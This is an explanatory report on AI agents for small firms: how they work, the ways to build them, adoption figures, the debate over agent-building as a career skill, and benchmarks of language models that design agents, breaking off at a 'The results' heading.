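# AI-Built Agents in Small Businesses: Reliability, Oversight and the Cost of Errors

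## AI agents, the tools that build them, and the small firms that use them

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, receives the result, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only writes answers, an agent can look up a customer, send an email, book an appointment or move money. Firms use agents to answer customers, keep accounts and update records. People with no software training can now set one up by describing the job in plain English.

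Tools that build agents have brought them within reach of small firms, meaning businesses with too few staff to employ anyone whose job is software or risk. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, launched a package for such firms in May 2026, Axios' *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* (2026) described AI labs racing into a largely untapped market of businesses with few staff and little time to experiment. Whether a small firm gains from an agent depends on how often the agent is right, what its mistakes cost, and whether anyone at the firm would notice them.

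### How an agent works

Suppose the owner of a twelve-person plumbing company knows boilers but has never written a program. She gets an agent that answers enquiries, quotes prices from the firm's list, books visits and issues refunds. It handles about 1,000 requests a month, or close to fifty every working day.

One evening a customer writes that her kitchen tap drips. She wants a price and a visit on Thursday. The agent then works as follows:

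1. Control code, an ordinary program around the model, assembles a text. It contains the owner's standing instructions, the customer's message, and a list of the available tools with a line on what each one does.
2. The model reads this text and produces a request in a fixed format: look up "tap repair" in the price list.
3. The control code runs the lookup and adds the result, say $140, to the text.
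4. The model reads the longer text and either requests another tool or writes a final reply.

On the next pass, the model might call a tool to look up Thursday's free slots, and on the one after that it might call another to book ten o'clock. It then writes to the customer without calling a tool, which ends the loop. The model only produces text, and the control code acts on the calendar and the bank account, so an owner can limit what an agent is able to do. Each pass builds on the earlier ones, so if the lookup returns the price of a different repair, the wrong figure stays in the text and the model will probably quote it.

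The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the instructions, the tools, any memory of earlier conversations, the checks and the control code. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the model and scaffold as one software system because the agent's behaviour comes from the parts acting together. The plumbing firm's agent could therefore perform badly even with a good model. A change to the instructions, a tool or the model can also disrupt behaviour that the firm had already accepted.

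A workflow follows steps in an order that someone fixed in advance. A model may carry out some of the steps, but it does not choose their order, as an agent can. In a workflow for the plumbing firm, a model would label each incoming message as a quote request, a booking or a complaint, and ordinary code would do the rest. This is easier to predict, but it works badly when a customer asks for a refund on last month's repair and a quote for a new one in the same message, unless someone planned for that case.

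In practice the two overlap. Zapier, a company whose software connects other companies' applications, places its products on a spectrum from rule-based automations to autonomous agents, with AI-assisted steps in between, and says most teams need a mix. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building Effective Agents*, as Ge and colleagues summarise it, advises developers to start with the simplest approach that could work. It recommends trying a single call to a model first, then a workflow if the subtasks are known, and using an agent only where the next step depends on the result of the last one. By that advice, much of the plumbing firm's work doesn't need an agent, since tasks such as quoting from a price list have known steps.

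### Four routes to an agent

Small firms rarely write an agent's scaffold by hand. They buy one, describe what they want to an agent-building tool, have an AI system program it, or bring in someone who can write it. These options differ in who writes the instructions, who tests the agent, and who can read the result.

| Route | Who writes the instructions | Who tests the agent | Who can read the result |
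|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made product | The maker; the owner picks tasks and connects accounts | The maker, in general; only the owner can test it on the firm's own work | The owner can read plans and drafts, but not the maker's scaffold |
| Plain-language builder | The owner, with the builder filling in the settings | The owner | The owner, for the most part |
| Coding agent | The coding agent, from the owner's description | The coding agent checks its own program; the owner tries some messages | Someone who reads code |
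| Consultant | The consultant, after talking to the owner | The consultant, while the job lasts | The consultant; the owner too, if the consultant chose a readable tool or left notes |

Anthropic's ready-made package runs on Claude Cowork, a version of Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude for Small Business with new automation workflows* (2026) reports that Cowork can carry out multistep tasks across several applications, while the standard version gives a single response to each prompt. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude for Small Business*, lists 15 prebuilt workflows in areas such as finance, sales and customer service, including chasing invoices, closing the month's books and sorting sales leads. Owners connect accounts they already have, such as QuickBooks for bookkeeping and PayPal. Claude can handle invoices, disputes and refunds through PayPal.

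The announcement says that the owner approves before anything "sends, posts, or pays", but also that she may let a task "run end-to-end" when she is ready. The first statement describes an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent. The second lets her approve less as her confidence grows. Anthropic also says that the user starts every task. This suits chasing invoices better than answering a stranger's enquiry at nine in the evening, so the plumbing firm would probably need another way to handle enquiries.

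A tool that builds agents from plain-language instructions fits that job more closely. The AI Agent Index entry *Zapier Agents* quotes Zapier's description of one such platform, where customers create agents "in minutes" by saying what they want. The agents watch for a trigger, such as a new email, and act without further prompting. Zapier released an early version in March 2024, renamed it Zapier Agents in January 2025 and made it generally available that December.

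Zapier has since begun folding these agents into its ordinary automations, which it calls Zaps. According to its migration guide, each agent becomes a fixed trigger followed by one AI step, which holds the original prompt and tools. The model still chooses among the tools, but within a Zap that the owner can see alongside her other automations. Collab365's *Zapier folds standalone Agents into normal Zaps* lists benefits for customers, including a run history, approvals for individual tools and a pause at 75 tasks in a run. For a non-specialist, someone who deploys an agent without training in software, testing or security, this is the easiest of the four routes to understand, but it leaves all the testing to her.

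A business owner can describe what she wants to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. A coding agent that builds another agent is called a developer agent. It writes a scaffold around an existing language model rather than creating a new model. Business software companies are opening their products to coding agents. In late 2026 Zapier released an open beta of a software kit that gives them access to more than 9,000 app integrations. Zapier handles logins and retries, while the coding agent writes the logic, including loops and unusual cases that ready-made actions do not cover. In December 2026 Claris, an Apple subsidiary, opened FileMaker to coding agents. Many firms keep their custom applications in this database program, and the agents can now build and change those applications directly, according to AppleInsider's *AI coding agents can now build & update FileMaker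 apps directly* (2026).

This route gives the plumbing firm the most freedom and the owner the least to read. If she asks for an agent that never refunds more than the customer paid, she cannot easily tell whether the code enforces that rule or whether it is only an instruction that the model usually follows.

A consultant can read the code but costs money, and AI companies have started to pay for some of that help. OpenAI's *OpenWorks* funds local partners who work with small firms free of charge, for example to launch an advertising campaign or build a tool that staff can keep using on their own. *OpenAI Launches OpenWorks, Paying Local AI Experts Up to $8,000 a Month* (Faisal, 2026) gives the terms of the pilot, which OpenAI announced on November 23, 2026 for 20 US communities. Partners receive a stipend of up to $8,000 a month in return for four full days of in-person help and one workshop,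 and each firm gets three free months of ChatGPT Business. Independently owned service firms qualify, so the plumbing company could apply. But partners spread their four days a month over several businesses, which gives them enough time to set up an agent but hardly enough to maintain it.

OpenAI also runs training for owners who would rather build for themselves. It opened a ChatGPT program for small businesses in July 2026 and began a partnership in September with America's SBDC, a network of advice centres for small firms. According to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT program for small businesses*, OpenAI said that 78% of participants in its earlier workshops built a functional AI workflow in one day. That is good evidence that beginners can get something running, but it doesn't measure how well those workflows hold up over a month of use with customers. The figure also comes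 from the company that sells the tool.

Whichever route the owner takes, she has to supply much of the specification, which is the full statement of what the finished agent must do, including exceptions and limits. The plumbing firm's price list gives $140 for a tap. It may omit one landlord's discount, or the rule that nobody quotes for gas work before seeing it, because everyone at the firm knows these things. A TechInformed article on small firms and agents reports that live business systems contain duplicate customer names and outdated product records, and that some exceptions exist only in an employee's memory. Large companies have data teams to sort this out, but in a small firm the work falls to whoever looks after the customer list between other duties. The owner also has little research to guide her. Ge and colleagues sorted the work on building agents into five stages of development,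 and the stage that establishes requirements had the smallest share of contributions.

Reading an agent's instructions does not tell an owner why it did what it did. Ge and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's engineers, whose research agent missed information that users could easily find. The team could not tell whether poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools caused the problem until they added a record of each step the agent took. A plumbing firm would need the same kind of record and someone to read it.

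### How many small firms use AI

The best US figures come from the Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a special set of questions and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%.

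The first figure counts every firm equally, while the second weights each firm by its number of employees. If nine firms have ten workers each, a tenth has 910, and only the largest uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms but 91% by employment. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms and 56.2% of employment, while about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. The unweighted 18% is therefore the better guide to small firms.

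Larger firms are more likely to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, which covers December 2025 to May 2026, reports that 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and under 20% of those with four or fewer. Over those months, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

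Other surveys give much higher numbers. A report from the payroll company Gusto found that two-thirds of small business owners use AI, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *Small Business Owners Are More Confident in Their Own Companies*. A Goldman Sachs survey put the share at 86%, according to Scribner (2026) in *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*.

Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. Goldman's 2,474 respondents had all taken part in the bank's training program for small businesses, and owners who sign up for business training are likely to be more willing than most to try new tools. The Census sample represents all firms, including the many that have no interest in AI.

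The surveys also differ in what they count as use. Until November 2025 the Census asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. It now asks about any business function, but Allen suggests that respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use. An owner who occasionally has a chatbot polish an advertisement might therefore report using AI to Goldman but not to the Census. Gusto's figure is a share of owners, and a person can use AI at work without the firm having adopted it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Allen adds that business leaders may now feel some pressure to report that they use AI.

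None of these percentages measures the use of agents specifically. The regular Census questions cover AI as a whole, and the older version listed "virtual agents" as just one example alongside voice recognition and machine learning. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, has given a figure for its own agents. According to AI Agent Store's *AI Agents News* (2026), 19% of the company's "Pro Plus" customers used them in August 2026, double the share earlier in the year. These customers already paid for HubSpot's software and had its agents close at hand, so the rate among small firms in general could be much lower.

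The businesses in the Goldman group were willing to use AI, but their spending and habits suggest that they used it lightly. Scribner reports that 73% of the businesses spent $100 a month or less on AI. The most common purpose, at 66%, was productivity, which covers chores such as taking notes and writing emails. Writing or debugging software was the least common, at 15%.

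## Is building agents the most valuable skill for knowledge workers?

Small firms can choose among several tools for building agents, but few of their staff have time to learn them. Some investors, writers and teachers therefore argue that anyone who can build agents has an unusually valuable skill. The strongest version of this claim is that building agents is the most valuable skill for a knowledge worker, meaning someone who works mainly with information, such as a bookkeeper, lawyer or office manager. Weaker versions are that it is a good way to get a job, or only that people comfortable with AI have an edge over those who avoid it.

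### Who makes the claim

In *AI Agents*, a session on the course platform Maven, Davison and Fisk call agents 2026's "most in-demand skill", which is close to saying that building agents is the most valuable skill for knowledge workers. They teach people to build agents, so they benefit if the public agrees. The AI Market Pulse, a website about the AI industry, calls building agents the most valuable skill to add in 2026, but only for AI engineers, who already program for a living.

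The investor Mark Cuban has made stronger and weaker versions of the claim. Fore (2025), in *Billionaire Mark Cuban says that 'companies don't understand' how to implement AI*, reports that in August 2025 he advised students to learn to customise a model, walk into a company and show the benefits, and said this would be "every single job" open to people leaving school. Coacci (2025), in *Billionaire Mark Cuban wants Gen Z job seekers to focus on this*, reports that three months later he gave narrower advice, telling graduates to build simple agents for small and medium-sized companies because a large company's IT staff probably know how to use AI already.

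More recent versions of Cuban's argument do not depend on workers building agents. Tech Times UK's *Mark Cuban Reveals the AI Side Hustle He'd Start at 16* (2026) describes a side job in which a young person learns to write good prompts, then helps local firms use ChatGPT and Gemini at low cost. Burleigh (2026), in *Billionaire Mark Cuban warns workers who push back on AI*, quotes him as saying that people who hesitate over AI will be "stuck at the office" while others go home.

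Paoli (2025) reports in *Mark Cuban says AI will be a baseline skill like email* that Cuban advises ZenBusiness, a platform for people starting small companies, and has a financial interest in it. In July 2025 ZenBusiness launched Velo, an agent that handles regulatory filings, research and website creation at no extra charge to customers. Cuban therefore gains when small firms adopt agents. Velo also competes with the graduates he advises, since a firm that gets an agent from ZenBusiness has less reason to hire someone to build one.

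Kevin O'Leary, another *Shark Tank* investor, says he would chase two opportunities if he were 25. One is helping firms with fewer than 500 employees implement AI. The other is developing data centres, and he has backed two very large data-centre projects himself, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Shark Tank's Kevin O'Leary says if he were 25 today, he'd chase*. O'Leary is describing business opportunities rather than ranking skills.

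Todd (2025) writes in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* that if he had to pick one recommendation, it would be to learn to deploy AI to solve real problems. That skill is broader than building agents, since it also includes spotting the problem, writing a clear specification, understanding what users want, and designing a system that checks for errors.

The forum essay *The capitalist agent* makes the most extreme prediction. It describes an AI system that runs a whole business, from finding customers to signing contracts, and predicts that the people best able to turn their business knowledge into such systems will profit most. Later in the scenario, the software leaks, anyone can start an AI-run business, and the human contributes only the idea. In this scenario, building agents is a very valuable skill for a while and then worth very little. The essay offers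 no data on how likely any of this is.

### What the argument needs

The strong form depends on five premises:

1. Small firms have a lot of work that agents could do at a profit.
2. Few people can build those agents.
3. The shortage of builders will last.
4. The builder gets most of the value, rather than the software vendor or the firm.
5. No other skill is worth more.

Much less has to be true for Cuban's advice to graduates to be sound. It works if, for the next few years, small firms have the work and lack the people to do it, and if they will pay a beginner's wage for it.

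### How much work there is, and who can do it

Cuban told Coacci that every company leaves work undone because someone would have to spend hours on a spreadsheet, count things, or check receipts. He's probably right, but if an owner won't pay a person to do a job, it's usually worth less to her than that person's time would cost.

Suppose that checking supplier invoices against deliveries at the twelve-person plumbing company would take ten hours a month at $30 an hour, which would cost $300. The owner leaves it undone, so suppose the checking is worth only $200 a month to her. An agent does it for $40 a month in fees, and a member of staff spends two hours, or $60, going through the invoices it flags. The gain is $100 a month, or $1,200 a year. A consultant who charges $800 a day would use up the first year's gain in a day and a half.

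The sum can be higher. If the owner leaves the job undone because nobody will take on ten hours of work a month, it could be worth more than $300. Agents can also take over work that the firm already pays for, such as answering enquiries. But a builder would still need many tasks, or many firms, to make a living. O'Leary relies on the number of firms. About 36 million US businesses have fewer than 500 employees, though that includes companies large enough to have their own IT department.

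Results at larger organisations give some reason for caution about the profit. Ivy Exec's *Do Executives Actually Need to Master AI Agents in 2026?* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 39% of organisations attributed any effect on their profits to AI, and an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return. Those companies had specialists to help them, though their projects were probably more complicated than checking a plumber's invoices.

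Whether builders are scarce depends on what they have to build. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) cites an OECD estimate that workers with specialised AI skills make up only around 1% of the workforce. Simple agents require less expertise. Cuban says that a "basic understanding of programming" and of how models create agents is enough, and most participants in OpenAI's workshops for small businesses got a workflow running in one day. The AI Market Pulse lists much harder requirements for engineers, including running several tool calls at once, handling the errors that result, and keeping track of an agent's state. Plenty of people can start an agent, so the shortage is of people who can build one that keeps working inside a business.

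### What job advertisements show

Lightcast, a labour-market data company, tracks the skills that employers mention in online job postings. For Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, it added a group of skills called "agentic AI", which includes terms such as "AI agents" and "agentic systems". Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that these skills appeared in 0.06% of US postings in 2024 and 0.23% in 2025. The share almost quadrupled but was still about one posting in 435. AI skills of any kind appeared in 2.5%.

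Hatton and Lowney, in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, put the number of agent-related job postings in 2025 at over 86,000. The thousand largest US companies by revenue placed roughly 30% of them, compared with 12% of all job postings. Consultancies such as KPMG and Accenture were also among the leading employers, because they build agents to sell. Six of the ten occupations that mentioned agent skills most often were technical. Titles such as "agent builder" were rare, and companies mostly wanted software developers and machine-learning engineers who could also build agents.

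This is weak evidence that agent building is the most valuable skill for knowledge workers in general. Most of the recorded demand is for engineers who can build agents and also have skills that take years to learn. An office manager who can set up an agent in Zapier would not qualify for many of these jobs.

The count also misses much of the market Cuban has in mind. A plumbing firm doesn't post a job ad when it pays a neighbour's daughter to build an agent, or when the owner builds one herself or asks her bookkeeper to learn how. On the other hand, some employers may mention agents in their ads because the word is fashionable. The 0.23% figure is a reasonable guide to formal hiring but a poor one to demand among small firms.

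### What the pay figures measure

Advertised pay for agent skills is high. Hatton and Lowney report a median salary of $153,000 for postings that mention them, compared with $141,000 for all AI postings and $125,000 for IT postings. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports a larger gap for AI skills in general. Across 16 sectors, advertised pay was 62% higher on average for jobs listing at least one AI skill than for jobs listing none, up from 57% in the previous year's edition. PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, drew on a collection of over a billion job ads from 27 countries and territories.

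PwC calculates the premium by comparing, within each sector, the average salary in postings that require an AI skill with the average in all other postings. It states that the estimates do not control for education, experience or location, so they do not compare similar workers, although PwC illustrates the premium with two similar lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills.

Suppose a retail chain advertises a $120,000 data scientist job that calls for AI skills and many $60,000 shop manager jobs that don't. PwC's method would put the AI premium at 100%. Yet the data scientist might earn just as much if the advertisement didn't mention AI, and taking a course in agents wouldn't raise a shop manager's salary to $120,000. Such differences between jobs may explain why PwC's largest premium, 118%, is in consumer markets, a sector with many low-paid jobs.

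Even pay comparisons within one occupation can mislead. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, point out that workers with AI skills may also be more motivated or have degrees from better universities. Firms that ask for AI skills may also pay all their workers more. Advertised pay therefore reflects the worker and the employer as well as the skill.

Castaneda and colleagues cite lower estimates from earlier research. One study found a premium of about 23% for AI skills, more than the premium for a master's degree. Another found around 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills in the UK. These findings suggest that PwC's 62% far overstates what one worker would gain by learning the skill. They don't show exactly how much of the 62% comes from comparing different jobs, because the studies cover different skills and labour markets.

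Stephany and colleagues avoided the problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the US, and showed them pairs of invented CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer. They randomly chose which CVs listed AI skills. The participants made 22,195 choices about whom to interview. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. For office assistants, the listed skills included automating workflows with Zapier, which is close to what someone needs to know to use a plain-language agent builder.

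This is the best evidence that the skill itself helps a job seeker, although the study received funding from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute and measured interviews rather than pay. It is also evidence of what employers believe, because recruiters rewarded claims of AI skills that nobody had checked. Adding a certificate to such a claim usually made little difference. Recruiters who seldom used AI themselves responded much less to claimed AI skills. That is a problem for Cuban's advice, because he recommends firms without AI experts.

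Castaneda and colleagues examined about ten million US vacancies posted between 2018 and 2025 and found that the pay premium for AI skills rose most among small and medium-sized companies after generative AI arrived in late 2022. Their data cover salaried jobs and all kinds of AI skills, so they don't measure the price of a finished agent.

OpenAI's OpenWorks pilot gives a rough idea of what a builder's time costs. Its stipend works out to up to $1,600 a day, counting the monthly workshop as a full day. But OpenAI pays the stipend, and owners may be willing to spend much less of their own money, since most businesses in Goldman Sachs's survey spent little on AI.

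### Whether the shortage will last

The main objection to the claim that building agents is the most valuable skill for knowledge workers is that AI systems are becoming able to build agents, and the tools for building them are becoming ordinary business software, such as Zapier's. People pay much less for a skill when a cheap product can do most of the same work.

Cuban himself told Paoli in July 2025 that AI would be a "baseline skill like email or Excel" within five years. Hatton and Lowney also use email as a comparison. Using it was once a special ability, but no company now employs an "Email Writer". They think building agents could become just as ordinary, but consider it equally likely that agent job titles will become common, as "social media manager" did. A baseline skill no longer earns extra pay, because everyone has it, but it can still be worth learning because a worker without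 it is at a disadvantage.

Todd gives four tests for skills that should gain value as AI improves: they are hard for AI, needed to deploy AI, useful for making things people want much more of, and hard for other people to learn. Agent building does well on deployment, and probably on demand, since cheaper agents would make more of that undone work worth doing. It does badly on both tests of difficulty. Todd writes that "anyone can develop this skill" by using the latest tools at work, and he lists coding among the skills with an uncertain future. When he wrote in June 2025, AI could complete software tasks of about an hour. Current models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

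His account of bank tellers shows how the value could rise before it falls. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers per US branch dropped from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment kept growing until 2008. Then online banking replaced more of the work and employment declined. Agent builders may now be in the growing phase, with better tools letting each one serve more firms. How long that phase lasts depends mostly on how soon an owner can get a dependable agent without a builder.

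PwC's data show a hint of the same pattern. PwC separates jobs in which AI takes over the simpler tasks from jobs in which it takes over the expert ones, and puts software developers and web technicians in the second group. Advertised salaries in that group rose 26% between 2021 and 2025, compared with 37% in jobs where AI took over the simpler tasks. Many things affect salaries, but technical skills that AI can supply do not look like the safest ones to invest in.

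### Who keeps the money

An agent can be worth a lot to a business without earning its builder much. Suppose an office assistant at the plumbing company builds one that saves $500 a month. The firm keeps the $500 unless she can negotiate a raise, for instance because a competitor would pay her more. Part of Cuban's case to small companies is that hiring a graduate for agent projects is "inexpensive for them". The low cost makes the graduate easier to hire, but it also leaves most of the gain with the owner.

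A consultant can do better by building an invoice checker once and selling it to fifty plumbing firms. He is then selling software and competing with vendors who can spread their costs over far more customers. Anthropic already offers prebuilt workflows for invoices and bookkeeping, and Velo comes at no extra charge. His remaining advantage is that he can visit each firm and fit the agent to the way it works.

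An owner who builds her own agent keeps what is left after the vendor's fees. Profits also go to the business owner in *The capitalist agent*, which therefore supports owning a firm that runs on agents more than it supports building agents for other people.

Cuban also suggests that workers will receive some of the value as free time. Burleigh counters with a report by ActivTrak, a company that sells software for tracking work. It compared 10,584 users over the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent rose in every category of activity, by between 27% and 346%, and time on email roughly doubled. If time on every activity had really risen by at least 27%, an eight-hour day would have grown to more than ten hours, so part of the rise probably comes from how the software recorded activity. People may also have adopted AI because they were getting busier. Still, the report doesn't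 support the idea that AI users gain free time.

### What becomes scarce instead

Defenders of the skill can reply that its value always lay in knowing the business, asking the right questions and judging the result, rather than in the technical work. People who can do these things will be scarce even when anyone can have an agent built. Osmani argues in *The Agent-Era Career* that when making things is easy, the difficult part is choosing something worth making. The talk *What will be left for us to work on?* names agency, taste and judgment as skills that complement AI. Even Davison and Fisk tell prospective students that expertise with particular tools is becoming a minimum requirement.

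At the plumbing company, an office manager who has never programmed might have these abilities. She knows about the landlord's discount and the rule against quoting for gas work without seeing the job. She also knows that late invoices cost the firm more than slow replies, so an agent should chase payments first. A skilled agent builder from outside would have to learn all this from her.

Employers seem to value this kind of judgment. Ivy Exec reports that when the recruitment firm Korn Ferry asked hiring leaders what they were looking for, critical thinking came first, at 73%, and AI-related skills came fifth. Korn Ferry's definition of critical thinking included spotting flaws in an AI system's output and knowing when to override it, so the two categories overlap. PwC reports that new tasks in the occupations most exposed to AI rely more on qualities such as empathy and creativity than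 new tasks in the least exposed ones. That fits the reply, although PwC scored the content of the tasks, not what employers pay for them.

AI may also take over some of this work. In *The capitalist agent* the human still supplies the business idea, and one reader objected that "The AI can do that too." The author replied that an AI would have no incentive to act on its idea, but this is a weak argument because an owner could tell it to. An AI system could also interview the office manager and write a better specification than she would. But it would still need her to supply facts that nobody has written down, and someone at the firm would have to decide what risks to accept. Judging whether an agent is working is harder than it sounds, and untrained people often do it badly.

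If an agent's value comes from knowledge of the business, building agents can't be the most valuable skill on its own. The studies of pay and hiring don't establish that it is either, because they mostly compare people or jobs with AI skills to those without, and seldom compare AI skills with selling, managing staff or knowing tax law. The answer would also differ between workers. A month learning to build agents might transform an experienced bookkeeper's job but do little for a graduate who has never seen a set of accounts. Todd himself places using AI alongside leadership, social skills and complex physical work.

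A version of the claim close to his holds up. For someone who already knows a line of work, learning to apply agents to it is a good use of a few weeks or months, and employers currently reward it. Cuban's advice to graduates is also sensible as a way into a first job, provided they use the job to learn the business. Of these skills, assembling agents is the most likely to lose market value, and how soon that happens depends on how well AI systems can do it themselves.

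## How language models build agents, and how good the results are

How soon an owner can do without a human builder depends on how well AI systems build agents. Researchers first studied an easy version of the job, in which the AI system can check every agent it writes against tasks with known answers. A small firm has no such tasks, so the system has to work out what the business needs by consulting its records and its owner. The systems researchers have tested are much worse at that.

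### Search against a known score

The scaffold around a model is ordinary code, so a model that can program can write one. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, turned this into a search. They gave GPT-4 a framework of fewer than 100 lines with a few basic functions, such as sending a question to a model. GPT-4 then had to write only one more function, which receives a task and returns an answer. The search went as follows:

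1. The researchers filled an archive with agents that people had designed. The simplest one just tells a model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. GPT-4 read the archive, described an idea for a new agent and wrote the code. It reviewed its own design twice to check that the idea was new.
3. The new agent answered practice questions with known answers. If the code failed, GPT-4 could revise it up to five times.
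4. The agent went into the archive with its score, and GPT-4 started on the next one.

Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds of this for a set of visual puzzles and 30 for each of four other subjects. To save money, they ran the agents themselves on GPT-3.5, a weaker model. On fresh questions in mathematics, the best agent from the search scored 53.4%, and the best human design 39.0%. In reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8 out of 100. The gains in science and general knowledge were under four points, which is close to the margin of error.

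The archive helped because good designs developed from mediocre ones. The best agent for the puzzles combined three ideas for criticising a draft answer, which GPT-4 had generated in rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of them had produced a high score straight away. Other researchers have built on the same loop, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls "sample-evaluate-iterate".

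The evaluation step is essential because adding instructions to a model does not reliably improve it. *LLM Agents Factory* (Belov, Kovtun and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain model with the same model given a profile that software had written for each question, with a role, a personality and a list of tools. These profiles lowered accuracy on all three sets of questions, in the worst case from 68.5% to 64.9%. Profiles picked from a prepared library of about 20,000 raised accuracy slightly above the plain model's on two sets and left it unchanged on the third.

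Hu and colleagues point out that they tested their method only on questions that an agent answers in a single step. None of their agents had to look up a customer, ask a follow-up question or issue a refund.

### The Meta-Agent Challenge

Hu and colleagues fixed the search procedure in advance, but today's coding agents can plan the work themselves. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it. Each coding agent got an isolated computer, a set of practice tasks and a service that scored any agent it submitted. It had 12 hours to build an agent for mathematics, science questions or programming contests, and 24 hours to build one for repairing software or doing jobs on the command line. The finished agent had to run on a fixed, fairly small model, so a high score had to come from a good scaffold. Lu and colleagues then tested the finished agent on hidden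 tasks. They repeated the whole process three times for each coding agent and subject.

They compared the results with agents that people had built. For software repair and command-line jobs, these were two established scaffolds, and the table shows the better of the two. For the other subjects, the comparison appears to be a minimal agent with standard prompts, which is easy to outperform.

| Subject | Human-built agent | Best AI-built agent, average | Its three runs |
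|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.3% | 78.3% | 76.7, 78.3, 80.0 |
| Science questions | 59.7% | 57.2% | 61.6, 52.0, 58.1 |
| Programming contests | 55.5% | 55.7% | 50.8, 58.5, 57.9 |
| Software repair | 63.7% | 60.9% | 64.0, 65.2, 53.6 |
| Command-line jobs | 32.6% | 39.3% | 39.3, 36.0, 42.7 |

The table makes the developer agents look better than they are overall because it shows only the best one in each subject, and those are three different Claude models. Of the 39 combinations of developer agent and subject, only five beat the human-built agent on average.

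Results also varied a lot between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built science agents that scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero. Claude Opus 4.6 built software-repair agents that scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 10 percentage points, while no human-built agent had one above 5.3. The comparison is a little unfair because the developer agents started from scratch each time, while the human-built agents were existing designs. Three human programmers working separately would also produce agents of different quality. But an owner who asks a coding agent to build an agent gets the result of only one run, which could be much better or worse than another.

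The best agents were simple. For mathematics and science, they asked the model the same question several times and took the most common answer. Developer agents tended to do better when they worked for longer and left more time between scoring attempts, but the number of attempts made little difference. Some finished agents failed completely because they did not save their answers as they went and had nothing to submit when time ran out.

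Building three agents and keeping the best helps guard against getting a poor one by chance, but this requires a way to score them, which the plumbing company's owner doesn't have.

### When nobody has written the specification

Whether a reply at the plumbing firm is correct can depend on unwritten rules, such as the landlord's discount, whereas a question in a mathematics test is complete and its answer is a number.

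The missing specification is also why there is no score. A test compares the agent's reply with a right answer, which comes from the specification. If the developer agent has to guess at the rules, it will guess the same way when it writes the tests. An agent that wrongly charges the landlord full price will then pass, because the test also expects full price.

Professional builders face this problem too, and solve it by reading a client's documents and asking questions. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026; pronounced "hyper-tau-bench") is a benchmark that tests whether developer agents can do the same.

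### How τ^τ-bench works

The researchers began with complete policies for four simulated businesses: an airline, an online retailer, a telecom company and a bank. They split each policy into single facts, such as a fee or a deadline. Language models then spread these facts across the kinds of files companies keep, including emails, chat logs, call recordings, spreadsheets, screenshots and flowcharts. This produced 2,868 files, some of which contain no relevant facts.

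For example, in one email thread at the bank, a manager decides after a week of discussion that the fee for using another bank's cash machine will be 1% of the withdrawal, up to $2.50. She adds that if a customer asks for $200 and the machine runs out of notes after $60, the fee applies to the $60. A customer-service agent for the bank needs both rules, and the second is easy to overlook.

In 20 of the 53 tasks, some requirements are not in any file. Another language model plays the client, a busy operations manager who knows them. The client answers fully when the developer agent asks about one of these points, but never volunteers a rule. It can also say which version is current when two documents disagree. In one retail task, the client holds 19 facts.

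The finished agent works with customers' orders and accounts through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. In ten tasks, the API does not behave as its manual describes. It might save a booking and then report that the request timed out, or return only part of a list. Fourteen tasks start with a faulty existing agent, as consulting jobs often do.

A serving budget also limits what the finished agent may spend on models in an average conversation. The developer agent can choose from about twenty models in most tasks outside banking, and from eight in many banking tasks. It can use a leading model throughout if the budget is generous, but has to use cheaper models or shorter instructions if the budget is tight.

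The developer agent has up to eight hours and no internet access. It never sees the final tests, so it has to invent its own practice customers. When it submits its work, language models play customers with hidden goals, such as cancelling a flight or disputing a fee. A conversation passes only if the agent leaves the right data in the business's records and tells the customer the right things. The score for a task is:

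S = max(0, R − p), where p = max(0, c/b − 1)

Here R is the average result over all the test conversations, c is the average cost of a conversation and b is the budget. Spending less than the budget doesn't raise the score. An agent that passes 60% of conversations and spends 10% more than its budget scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. An agent that spends twice its budget scores zero, even if it passes every conversation.

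### The results

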